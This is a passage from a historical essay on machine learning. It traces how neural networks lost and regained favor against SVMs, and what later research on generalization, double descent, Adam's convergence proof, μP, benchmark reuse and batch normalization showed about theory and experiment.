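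Prechelt did the classifying himself and admitted that his data probably contained errors, though he thought his conclusions would survive a large margin of error. A more serious limitation for explaining the decline is that he had no comparison group. Papers on SVMs or Bayesian networks may have been just as careless, so his counts show that the published case for neural networks was poor but not that it was worse than the case for their rivals. He mentions an earlier survey of computer science in general, in which one of his two journals scored far above average, but that survey measured only how much space articles gave to evaluation.

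He also observed that no theory could predict quantitatively how a new algorithm would behave, so researchers had to find out by experiment. One remedy he proposed was public collections of test problems, which he said existed only in a few fields, such as speech and character recognition. Neural networks later made their best-known gains in fields that had such collections.

### LeCun's numbers in 2007

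By 2007 the evidence was much better. LeCun, in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, a talk given that year, told the NIPS community that it suffered from an "acute convexivitis epidemic". Researchers treated convexity as a virtue in any new model, he said, when it was often a limitation. His slides listed the best error rates on the MNIST digits, in percent:

| Method | Original training images | Plus shifted, turned or stretched copies | Plus elastically warped copies |
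|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, 800 hidden units | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| SVM | 1.40 | 0.80 | not listed |
| Convolutional network | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The second and third columns show results with extra training images made by altering existing ones. A slightly rotated 3 is still a 3, so nobody has to label the new image. Elastic warping bends a digit as if it were drawn on a rubber sheet.

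With the original images, the SVM gets 20 more images right out of 10,000 than the plain network, a difference that could easily be luck. The convolutional network gets 60 more right than the SVM, which is unlikely to be luck. Comparing the SVM's 1.40 with the convolutional network's 0.40 would be unfair, because only the convolutional network's figure relies on warped training images. When both use shifted and turned copies, the SVM scores 0.80 and the convolutional network 0.60, a difference of 20 images. The SVM with distorted copies also matches the convolutional network without them. The entries within a row are not exactly the same system, since the SVM has a Gaussian kernel in the first column and a polynomial kernel of degree 9 in the second. From digits alone, a cautious judge would have said that convolutional networks were probably somewhat better.

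Digits are an easy case, because each one sits alone in the middle of a blank square. LeCun's other experiment used photographs of toys, such as animals, trucks and airplanes, taken in pairs by two cameras. On a version with centered objects and plain backgrounds, an SVM misclassified 11.6 percent and a convolutional network 5.8 percent. LeCun then used a harder version, with objects off center and cluttered backgrounds, which had 291,600 training and 58,320 test images. There the results were:

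| Method | Error on cluttered images (percent) |
|---|---|
| SVM with Gaussian kernel | 43.3 |
| Convolutional network | 7.8 |
| Convolutional network with an SVM as its last layer | 5.9 |

The SVM does badly because its kernel compares two images pixel by pixel. Two photographs of the same truck in different positions have few matching pixels, while a truck and a giraffe in front of the same wallpaper have many. Such an SVM would need stored examples of nearly every object in every position against every background. The convolutional network learns features that respond to a wheel wherever it appears in the image.

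For the last result, LeCun trained the convolutional network, removed its final layer, and trained an SVM on the features that the remaining layers produced. This combination did better than either method alone. Training the SVM was still guaranteed to reach a global minimum, and that guarantee was useful once the network had found good features. On raw pixels, the SVM had lacked a suitable representation, which is the limitation Burges had pointed to when he wrote about the choice of kernel.

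LeCun ran the comparison with his own network, so Efron's warning about researchers who tune their favorite method applies, but a gap of 35 points is too large for tuning to explain. A better objection is that hardly anyone in computer vision gave raw pixels to an SVM. They trained it on features designed by hand, such as counts of edges in each direction. LeCun's network had beaten an SVM used as a complete system, but he had not compared it with the best work in vision.

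### Why so many researchers left

LeCun says people left neural networks because they preferred methods with theorems. He told Mitchell that the networks performed well but their theory "was not satisfactory", while the theory of other methods was easier. Mitchell similarly remembers speakers in the 1990s taking care to say they worked on "principled" Bayesian methods. The NIPS correlation also fits this explanation.

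But some of the hostility had nothing to do with theorems. In 2011 LeCun and his colleagues submitted a paper on a convolutional network to the main computer vision conference. The network labelled every pixel of a photograph by the kind of object it belonged to. LeCun says it matched the best accuracy and was fifty times faster than the next best system. All three reviews were very negative. One objection was that there was no need to learn features that could be designed by hand. LeCun thinks the reviewers mostly did not believe that a method they had never heard of could work so well. They were defending the methods they knew, which had no theoretical guarantees either.

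Speech researchers had never worried much about convexity. LeCun notes in his slides that speech recognizers relied on hidden Markov models, which are non-convex, because they worked better. The preference for convexity was therefore mostly limited to the machine-learning community around NIPS. Elsewhere, neural networks were out of favor for other reasons.

In an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, Hinton said that in the 1990s other methods "did as well or better than neural nets on many problems" and were easier for a novice to apply. This deserves considerable weight because Hinton had every motive to say otherwise. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another neural-network researcher, wrote in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that SVMs and other non-neural methods dominated many practical applications in the decade around 2000. SVMs also gave the same answer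 on every run. Convolutional networks, by contrast, had a reputation for needing an expert. One of LeCun's slides, titled "Only Yann can do it" (NOT!), disputes this by citing an amateur programmer who had built one and put the code online. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt tried to correct the same impression with a "do-it-yourself" design that left out most of the usual tricks.

Hinton's main explanation is that computers in the 1990s were, by his estimate, thousands of times too slow for backpropagation to do its best, and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. The second figure is about right for images. LeCun had about 5,000 training digits in 1988, and the network that won in 2012 had 1.2 million photographs, about 240 times as many. Hinton also separates two kinds of problem. In what he calls the statistical kind, each case has fewer than a hundred measurements, the data are noisy,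 and the structure is fairly simple, so the danger is mistaking noise for structure. He would use an SVM or something similar for these. Images and speech have thousands of measurements, little noise, and a lot of complicated structure, and the difficulty is representing it. This fits the record well, since Breiman's hepatitis data are of the first kind, as were many of the problems that statisticians and machine-learning researchers tested their methods on in the 1990s.

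*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) also treats unsuitable hardware as an important cause, and adds that researchers misapplied statistical learning theory. They concluded that a large network was bound to overfit, and so the field "trapped itself" with small models. I doubt this explains most of the decline, because researchers readily used SVMs that worked in spaces of millions of dimensions. They objected to a large number of weights in neural networks in particular. LeCun even credits SVMs with a lesson in favor of large networks. His slides say that gradient descent is unreliable when a network is just big enough for its task, and that the remedy is to make the network much larger than necessary and then restrain its weights.

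Part of the decline was accidental. The group with the strongest results stopped work because its company, AT&T, split itself up in 1996. LeCun stayed with AT&T, but the engineers who turned his networks into products went to another company, Lucent, and the patents on convolutional networks went to NCR, where he says nobody knew what a convolutional network was. He spent about five years compressing scanned documents for the internet and returned to neural networks only in 2002.

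These explanations apply to different people. A bank or a biologist who chose an SVM in 2000 was probably right to, given the results and the effort involved. Slow computers and small datasets explain why networks could not yet outperform other methods on photographs of ordinary scenes. Neither explains why referees discouraged work on networks. LeCun's complaint is strongest here, though theorems were only part of the reason. *Deep Nets* (2018), a review of computer vision, attributes the rises and falls of neural networks partly to intellectual fashion. This fashion reinforced itself, because fewer papers meant fewer students and fewer referees who understood the subject, which led to even fewer papers.

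It is hard to say how much this slowed the field. On Hinton's account, networks could not have won much before 2010 anyway, so the lost decade mattered less than it seems. But the 2003 results and the results on cluttered toys needed only the computers of the time, and the advances in training that came after 2006 might have come sooner if more people had been looking for them. I guess that the field lost some years, but fewer than the ten LeCun claims. These accounts also come mostly from the winners, and nobody has interviewed the referees.

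### "When empirical evidence and theory disagree"

LeCun gave a general rule on one slide of his 2007 talk: "When empirical evidence and theory disagree, the theory is wrong." The rule fits the theorems of this episode badly, because none of them disagreed with the evidence. It is good advice about a theory in physics, which can describe the world wrongly.

These experimental results did not contradict the theorems. Vapnik's bound on a big network's error was above 100 percent, so the measured error of about 1 percent was within it. As far as anyone knows, SVM training also reached the lowest point of its loss on the cluttered toys, as the convexity theorem implies, but the resulting classifier still got 43.3 percent wrong. Blum and Rivest's theorem was about learning every possible training set perfectly, while LeCun's networks only had to learn particular ones well enough. A measurement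 can conflict with a theorem only if one of the theorem's assumptions is false. If a classifier's error on new images did exceed Vapnik's bound, the likely explanation would be that those images came from a different source than the training images.

The mistake was in the step from the theorems to a choice of method. Some people reasoned that networks would do badly because they had no guarantee of reaching the lowest loss, or that SVMs would do well because they had one. Neither conclusion follows. LeCun made this point about another theorem, noting that kernel methods can approximate any function but that this "says nothing about the efficiency of the representation".

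He then used a theorem to argue for deep networks. To decide whether a string of N ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones, a deep circuit needs N − 1 simple gates, but a circuit limited to two layers of ANDs and ORs needs exponentially many. For 20 digits, that means 19 gates versus 524,288. The result is correct, but a neural network's units add up weighted inputs, and a single hidden layer of about N such units can also solve the problem. So the theorem gave a reason to try deep networks but did not prove that images require them. LeCun recommended using theory this way, to "expand our creativity, not to restrict it", on the same slide as his maxim, and Vapnik's theory had led to the SVM in the same way.

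A second rule on the slide holds up better. If experiments suggest something that nobody can prove, LeCun wrote, "it just means the theory is inadequate". A missing proof is no evidence against a method, but experiments also need interpreting. In the same talk, LeCun called the evidence for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after a few examples at a time, "overwhelming" and listed L-BFGS, a rival procedure, among those that work less well. Four years later, a Stanford group found that an off-the-shelf L-BFGS was often preferable, according to *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011), a conference report. LeCun's claim was broader than his experiments supported, and the people who revived neural networks made a larger mistake of this kind about their own best idea.

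### The return, 2004–2012

After 2003, work on neural networks depended on a few researchers and a small amount of long-term funding. LeCun had moved to New York University, Hinton was in Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio was in Montreal. Schmidhuber's group in Lugano also continued. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research paid for a program on neural computation and perception, led by Hinton. LeCun says that he, Hinton and Bengio wanted it to revive the machine-learning community's interest in neural networks. In Laudan's terms, the institute funded the pursuit of a method that most of the field no longer accepted.

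Their first success was pre-training, in 2006. Networks with many layers had been hard to train because the gradient tends to shrink on its way back from the output. The smooth on-off units of the time multiply it by a slope of at most 0.25 at each layer. With weights of about 1, less than a thousandth remains after five layers, so the early layers hardly learn. Hinton got around this by training the layers one at a time, without labels. The first layer learns features from which it can reconstruct the image, the second learns to reconstruct those features, and so on. Backpropagation then adjusts the whole stack using the labels. This cut a plain network's error on the MNIST digits from about 1.5 percent to 0.95, well below the SVM's 1.40.

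Hinton, LeCun and Bengio concluded that deep networks needed pre-training, and LeCun told Mitchell that they were "all obsessed" with it. But it turned out that backpropagation could train deep networks without it, given properly scaled inputs, a few other tricks, and units that output either zero or their input, so that their slope is 1 whenever they are active. The evidence that pre-training helped convolutional networks had always been thin. In LeCun's slides, it lowers their error from 0.70 to 0.60 percent, or from 0.49 to 0.39 percent with warped images. Each difference amounts to ten test images and could be chance. Although the idea was mistaken, it mattered because it persuaded people to try deep networks again.

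Neural networks regained respectability slowly. In 2007 the three proposed an official NIPS workshop, and when the organizers refused, they held an unofficial one with Canadian funding that drew hundreds of people. They had also begun to say "deep learning" because, according to LeCun, people mocked the term "neural net". By 2011 the International Conference on Machine Learning had four sessions on neural networks, and the conference report that year described the "once disreputable" term as back in use. The report also described work by Andrew Ng's group at Stanford, which had found that single-layer networks could do surprisingly well and that some convolutional designs came close to the best results even with random weights. In 2011 it was therefore still reasonable to doubt that depth or learning mattered as much as the design of the network.

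Speech recognition gave stronger evidence. Existing recognizers used a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture to identify the sound in each slice of a recording. In 2009 Hinton and two students replaced that part with a neural network in a summer project at Microsoft. Within months they matched a system that the company had developed for more than a decade, according to the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Communications of the ACM. In 2011 Microsoft researchers reported that a deep network had cut the word error rate on recorded phone calls from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. The engineers who made these comparisons already had a good system and had no stake in the older dispute over convexity.

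The result that convinced almost everyone came in 2012, in the ImageNet competition, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network with about 60 million weights, trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Their error rate was 15.3 percent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 percent. The runner-up used features designed by hand, which provided the comparison missing from LeCun's toy experiment. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had trained on extra ImageNet photographs. The other five alone reached 16.4 percent, so the extra data explain little of the gap. On the competition's 2010 data, one of their networks had an error rate of 17.0 percent, which they described as "considerably better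 than the previous state-of-the-art" (quoted in Campolo, 2025, *Loss*).

Other people had set the problem and chosen the test photographs, and the rivals had spent years refining their methods, so there was little to object to. Computer vision changed within about two years. LeCun says that the main vision conference accepted no neural-network papers in 2012 and only neural-network papers by 2014. He is exaggerating, but *Deep Nets* also complains that by 2018 it sometimes seemed hard to publish anything else.

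Vapnik was not persuaded. At a 2015 conference, he compared studying learning to trying to build a Stradivarius, and practical engineering to playing the violin, which a person can do beautifully without understanding how the instrument works. KDnuggets reports his view that deep learning distracted the field from its real purpose of understanding mechanism. He had a fair point about the lack of understanding, since three years after ImageNet nobody could have supplied the conditions and bounds that Jackel had expected by 2000, but by then this was a weak reason not to use the networks.

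## What later research showed about the proofs and the test results, 2016–2026

When Vapnik complained in 2015 that deep learning lacked understanding, many theorists hoped to provide that understanding soon. They agreed that counting weights was the wrong way to measure a network's complexity. They were looking for a better measure, like the one in Bartlett's bound, by which networks trained in practice would count as simple. In late 2016 an experiment that was easy to run showed that a large family of such measures could not work.

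### One network, two sets of labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the same networks, with the same settings, on standard collections of labelled photographs and on copies in which every label had been replaced with a random one. Random labels contain nothing to learn, so one would expect training to stall or slow sharply. The table gives accuracies in percent for two networks trained without any of the usual methods for preventing overfitting.

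| Network and data | Labels | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 | true | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 | random | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20 | 0.11 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in 10 categories, so guessing gets 10 percent right. ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 categories, so guessing gets 0.1 percent right. The larger network, trained on ImageNet, memorized about 1.2 million arbitrary labels, though nobody had adjusted its settings for the task. Fitting random labels took only a few times longer than fitting true ones. The networks also memorized labels for images made of random pixels. When the group randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily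 with the share of false ones. The networks evidently learned the real pattern and stored the exceptions at the same time.

To see what this does to the theory, take any guarantee with the shape of Vapnik's:

true error ≤ training error + B,

where B depends only on the class of classifiers and the number of examples. Such a guarantee has to hold for every source of data, and photographs with random labels are one possible source. On that source the CIFAR-10 network made no training errors and got 90.2 percent of the test images wrong, so B must be at least about 0.90, barring a freak training set. B takes no account of the labels, so it has the same value when the labels are true. For the useful network, then, the guarantee can promise only an error below about 90 percent, which guessing also achieves. The measured error was 14.25 percent. Better mathematics can't lower B, because the experiment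 measured a floor under it.

If B described only the networks that gradient descent can reach, as a theorist might propose, the class would still be too large, because gradient descent reached both CIFAR-10 networks in the table. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if training effectively worked within a simple class, random labels would have produced a high training error, and they didn't.

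Zhang and colleagues also considered the standard alternatives to the VC dimension. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit coin-flip labels, which is nearly what the experiment tested, so for these networks it should be close to its maximum of 1. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the result of training. It depends only on the training procedure, so it too has the same value for true and random labels. The usual methods of preventing overfitting did not explain the difference either. The ImageNet network still memorized 91 percent of the random labels with two of these methods on. With all of them off, it still classified 59.8 percent of new photographs correctly, compared with 77.8 percent when all were on.

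"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (2016) proves that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels to n distinct examples with d inputs each. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is 120,784 weights. The proof turns each image into a single number, a weighted sum of its pixels, and sorts the images by that number. It gives each image a hidden unit that switches on just below the image's number, then goes through the images in order, setting each unit's outgoing weight so that its image gets the desired label. Each unit is off for all earlier images, so setting its weight doesn't change their labels.

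*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training a network on random labels first can help it with a later task, because the network learns properties of the images as well as memorizing the labels. It can also hurt, because the later layers become too specialized. This doesn't change the main conclusion that an account of why networks generalize has to refer to the data, which Vapnik's theory deliberately left out.

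### Bounds that moved the wrong way

Theorists responded with bounds that used quantities measured on the trained network, such as how far its weights had moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested these bounds as the number of training images, m, grew. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on MNIST, updating the weights after every image. The test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, while the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, using sixteen times as many images would cut the error to less than a third and make the bound more than six times larger. The bounds grew because the weights move further when there are more examples to fit, and the bounds increase with that distance.

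This is a worse flaw than looseness, because Burges's bound was loose but still moved with the error. Anyone who used these newer bounds to decide how much data to collect would have collected less. They behaved better when the network processed more images per update.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that the trouble can lie in uniform convergence itself. In their simplest example, each input has a few numbers that carry a signal and many more that are random noise. Gradient descent learns the signal, plus a trace of the noise in each training example. The trace hardly affects new inputs, so the true error is tiny. But if the sign of all the noise in the training set is reversed, the same classifier gets every example wrong, because the trace now pushes each one toward the wrong label. This mirrored set was just as likely to be drawn as the original.

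Uniform convergence requires every classifier in the class to have similar training and true errors on any training set. Even if the class contains only the classifiers that training would actually produce, all with a true error of at most ε, it still includes the one trained on the mirrored set. That classifier's error on the original set is nearly 100 percentage points higher than its true error, so the bound is at least 1 − ε. The proof covers constructed examples and leaves open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with an explicit penalty on large weights.

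This does not contradict Vapnik's theorem that uniform convergence is unavoidable. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning in general without explaining why one algorithm does well on one data source, which was what practitioners were asking.

Kernel machines had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues fitted all 60,000 MNIST labels exactly with a kernel machine, without a penalty term, by solving a system of linear equations. The computation took under three minutes, and the test error was 1.2 percent, slightly better than the SVM's 1.40. Adding a penalty didn't improve it. When they filtered the images first, the error fell to 0.6 percent, but the norm of the weights rose from about 220 to 390. In an SVM a larger norm means a narrower margin, and Vapnik had attributed SVMs' ability to generalize to the width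 of the margin.

In 2018 Mikhail Belkin, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal trained kernel machines to fit deliberately false labels and found that they still did well on new cases. Nagarajan and Kolter report that the norms in the kernel bounds also grew with the number of examples when the labels were noisy. By 2018 it was clear that kernel machines, like networks, could succeed in conditions where their theory gave no prediction, although around 2000 many people had thought that SVMs had a theory of generalization and networks did not.

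### The second descent

Belkin, Ma and Mandal, with Daniel Hsu, then extended the textbook account of overfitting in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). In the textbooks, test error follows a U-shaped curve. It falls as a model becomes more flexible, then rises once the model starts fitting random quirks in its training data. In their extended curve, the error peaks where the model is just flexible enough to fit the training data exactly, then falls again as flexibility increases, sometimes below the first minimum. They called this double descent.

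Fitting a curve to ten noisy points shows why this can happen. With three adjustable coefficients, the curve is too stiff to follow the points. With ten, exactly one curve goes through all of them, and it usually swings widely in between. With a thousand, infinitely many curves go through them, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients, which can swing much less than the only curve available with ten. This also suggests why LeCun's advice to make a network much larger than necessary worked.

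Double descent is less regular than its name suggests. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that seeing the peak in test error can require testing many closely spaced model sizes under particular conditions. The pattern was also older than it looked. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites papers from 1989, 1990 and 2000, the first two in physics journals. So when Breiman asked in 1995 why networks with very many parameters don't overfit, parts of an answer were already in print.

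### Adam, a popular method with a false proof

The theory of training also produced a test of how much proofs matter to practice. Most people who train large networks use Adam, an optimizer that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014. For each weight w with gradient g, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

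w ← w − α · m/(√v + ε)

Here α is the step size, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages. Dividing by √v makes the steps relatively larger for weights with small gradients. Kingma and Ba published a proof that Adam converges on convex problems.

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) found that the proof was wrong. The proof assumed that each weight's effective step size never increases, but the step size does increase whenever v shrinks fast enough. The paper also gave a simple problem on which Adam fails. A single weight x must stay between −1 and 1, and the slope of the loss repeats the cycle C, −1, −1, with C above 2.

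When C = 3, the three slopes add up to 1, so the best position is x = −1. Plain gradient descent moves toward it, going 3 units left and then 2 units right in each round. Adam with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1 moves the wrong way. Once the averages settle down, √v is about 2.86 after the steep slope and about 1.31 and 1.04 after the two gentle ones. Adam therefore moves 1.05 units left, then 0.76 and 0.97 right, for a net drift of 0.68 to the right in every round. It ends at x = +1, the worst point available. This happens because the steep slope raises v and so shrinks Adam's step to the left, but its effect on v has mostly faded by the time the gentle slopes arrive, so the steps to the right shrink much less.

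They proved that for any settings with β₁ < √β₂ there is a convex problem on which Adam fails in this way. The usual settings all meet that condition, and *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) lists BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as language models trained with such settings. Reddi and his colleagues proposed a corrected version, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Phuong and Phong, 2019) then identified an error in AMSGrad's proof as well and repaired it. Heilman and Mohanty extended the counterexample to all values of β₁ and β₂ and to Muon, a newer optimizer. They remark that Adam still appears more widely used than AMSGrad, despite Adam's weaker guarantees.

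Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain why Adam worked for engineers despite the 2018 theorem. The theorem shows that once β₁ and β₂ are fixed, one can find a problem on which Adam fails to converge. Engineers start with a problem and can adjust β₁ and β₂ to suit it. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that, for a fixed problem, Adam converges if β₂ is large enough and β₁ < √β₂, though only to the neighborhood of points where the gradient is zero, which need not be good solutions. With a small β₂ it can diverge. They tested 2,500 combinations of settings on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the pattern of good and bad results matched the theory. They advise raising β₂ when batches are small.

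No one has pointed to any harm from engineers ignoring the failed proof. The counterexample was more useful as an explanation than as a warning, because practitioners had already seen Adam fail on some tasks, such as those with very many possible outputs. In those tasks, a few batches give large, informative gradients and the rest give small ones. The counterexample is a toy problem that reproduces this situation. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the counterexample paper a best paper award in 2018 and the Adam paper its Test of Time award in 2025, and both choices seem defensible.

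### A theory that paid for itself

Before training a large network, researchers must choose many settings, such as the step size and the scale of the random starting weights. They usually train with different settings and keep the best. But many trials are too expensive when a model costs millions of dollars to train, and settings that work on a small model often fail on a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and their colleagues found that the best step size for plain networks on CIFAR-10 changed about tenfold as the width, the number of units per layer, grew from 256 to 8,192. They also derived a remedy from theory.

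Their simplest example shows the cause of the problem. A network with one input, n hidden units and one output computes f(x) = (V·U)x, where U and V are lists of n weights. In the standard setup, the initial entries of U have a typical size of 1 and those of V a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps the initial output moderate. One step of gradient descent adds θU to V, where θ depends on the error. The new output contains the term θ(U·U)x, and U·U is a sum of n squares, so it is about n. Doubling the width therefore doubles the jump in the output. An engineer can compensate by shrinking the step size, but then other layers learn too slowly.

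The Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, instead scales each layer's starting weights and step size separately. In the example, it starts V with entries of size 1/n and divides V's step size by n, so the troublesome term becomes θ(U·U)x/n, which stays near θx at any width. It also multiplies U's step size by n, so that U changes by a similar amount at any width. Yang and his colleagues derived such rules by asking which scalings let every layer keep learning as the width goes to infinity. If the network approaches a definite limit as it widens, its best settings should too, so engineers can find them on a small network and copy them to a large one.

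Settings tuned on a small model also worked on larger models that people wanted to train. Researchers tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The result beat the published scores for that model, and the tuning took 7 percent as much compute as training the large model once. They also tuned BERT-large, which has 350 million weights, through a model with 13 million, using about as much compute as one full training run. The comparisons are with scores that other people had published, so part of the gain may come from poor tuning of the originals. Settings that control overfitting don't transfer, and the transfer may fail for different data or tasks.

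μP succeeded without a proof that it would work at any particular width, since its derivation concerns infinitely wide networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) acknowledges that the theory does not fully account for how well the transfer works at practical sizes. But the theory predicted that the best step size would stop changing as the width grew, which anyone could check in an afternoon on small models. The guarantee published with Adam proved false, and the method succeeded for other reasons. With μP, engineers used the theory to decide what to change, and they could measure the savings.

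### How well the test results held up

The case for judging methods by results assumes that test scores are reliable. By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet test images for most of a decade, and so much reuse could have made the scores misleading. To check, Benjamin Recht, a coauthor of the random-label paper, and three colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran the existing models on them.

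Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test images. AlexNet, which won in 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent, and the best model tested fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. The ranking barely changed, and a system with hand-designed features, of the kind AlexNet had displaced, came last on both sets. Later models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. If people had fitted their models to the old test images, the later models should have lost the most, because they had the benefit of years of comparisons on those images.

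Recht and his colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Another group, led by Logan Engstrom, argued in 2020 that much of the drop in accuracy came from the way Recht's group had matched new images to old ones, and estimated that fewer than 4 points of it remained unexplained. On either account, ImageNet was a good guide for choosing between two methods, but 82.9 percent was too high an estimate of accuracy on fresh photographs. A guarantee based on the old test set would also have failed, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source, and a careful attempt to sample that source again had missed it slightly.

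Rankings are less reliable when researchers tune some methods harder than others. *Tensor Programs V* says many published baselines are hard to compare for this reason. Under the standard setup, wide networks sometimes did worse than narrow ones even with the best step size, so a researcher could easily have concluded that width was harmful. Efron's warning applies to comparisons within deep learning as much as to those between networks and SVMs.

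### An explanation that failed

Good results can also lead people to accept a bad explanation. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which rescales each unit's outputs, within every batch of training examples, to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before further adjustment. With it, they matched the accuracy of an existing ImageNet network in one-fourteenth of the training steps. They argued that as the early layers learn, the distribution of their outputs keeps shifting, so the later layers have to keep adapting. They called this "internal covariate shift" and said that normalization helped by reducing it. The explanation sounded reasonable, and people repeated it for years.

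In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and three colleagues at MIT tested the explanation that batch normalization helps by reducing shifts in the inputs to later layers. They added random noise after the normalization, with a different mean and variance at every step, so that these inputs shifted even more than in an ordinary network. If the explanation were right, the noise should have cancelled the benefit, but the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalized one and much better than the ordinary one. They argued instead that normalization makes the loss surface smoother, so that gradients stay informative over longer steps. Engineers were right to use batch normalization under either explanation, but researchers who designed new methods to reduce the shift were misled.

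Rahimi had used the same example a few months earlier, in his "alchemy" speech of December 2017. He said he was happy to fly in airplanes he only vaguely understood, but that the field had made batch normalization a foundation without evidence that it reduced internal covariate shift, or even a clear account of what that was. LeCun replied that engines and aircraft came before their theories, and the dates support him. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot's founding work on thermodynamics appeared in 1824. But nobody in the exchange had proposed to stop building until a theory arrived. The Wright brothers also spent the autumn of 1901 testing small wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel, because they no longer trusted the published tables of lift. Rahimi was asking for "simple experiments" like these, and the MIT test of batch normalization was another. The history of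 engines shows that a missing theory is a poor reason to give up a working method, but it doesn't justify accepting whatever explanation comes with the method, and Rahimi was right that the explanation for batch normalization lacked evidence.

### Learning mechanics

In April 2026 Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that a theory of deep learning was forming, and offered five lines of evidence. They conceded that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning, and that training and applying large models "remains more alchemy than science". They proposed to study training as physicists study motion, and called this approach learning mechanics. The theory would describe how the weights move during training, predict aggregate quantities such as the loss, and use well-tested approximations where proofs are out of reach.

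Theorists begin with simplified networks that they can solve exactly. Without the step that makes each unit's response nonlinear, the equations of training can be solved for suitable data and starting weights, and the network learns the strongest patterns first. Real networks also often learn simple functions first. Another simplification treats the network as linear in its weights. Training then becomes a kernel method, and the theory can accurately predict the network's test error. But such a network never develops new features, so it misses much of what real networks are good at.

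The second line of research is about limits, mainly infinite width, where the behavior of a huge number of units averages out. Depending on how the weights scale with width, a very wide network either keeps the features it started with or learns new ones.

The third line of research has found simple laws by measurement. One concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. In a simple bowl with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, each step lands farther from the bottom than the last, so training should diverge. In experiments that use the whole training set for every step, sharpness rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. Later work explains this by showing that the overshooting itself pushes the weights toward regions of lower curvature. The power laws that relate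 a model's loss to its size, data and computation also belong here, although no theory can yet reliably predict their exponents.

The fourth line of research is the theory of how to set hyperparameters, and μP is its best example. A simpler example is the rule that doubling both the batch size and the step size keeps plain stochastic gradient descent on nearly the same path. Engineers were using this rule before theorists explained it. The fifth is the study of behavior that recurs across different systems. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise, and models trained in different ways seem to develop similar internal representations.

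Simon and his colleagues prefer "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds", and the results of the previous decade mostly support that preference. The law that relates the pressure of a gas to its volume and temperature is useful even though some arrangement of the molecules would violate it. For every choice of Adam's settings, there is a convex problem on which it fails, but engineers needed to know how it behaves on their own problems. However, a prediction about averages assumes that we know what is typical. It can accurately predict the average loss over a million test cases without showing what the model does on a rare kind of input. Worst-case bounds were meant to cover such inputs, and learning mechanics doesn't replace them for that purpose.

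They also answer people who think the project is hopeless or pointless. To the complaint that theorists have tried for decades without success, they reply that large networks have only recently given them so much to explain, that experiments on networks are unusually easy to run because every weight and gradient can be measured, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. To those who find language models too complicated, they reply that a theory of one component can be useful without a theory of the whole, as μP was. Others object that what matters is a model's behavior, which equations about weights can't describe. The reply is that neural networks, like living things, need a physics, a biology and a psychology, and that learning mechanics supplies only the physics.

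Some expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and his colleagues think AI is unlikely to do this alone and suddenly, but they give little evidence for that forecast. They add that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee such systems, which holds even if the forecast is wrong.

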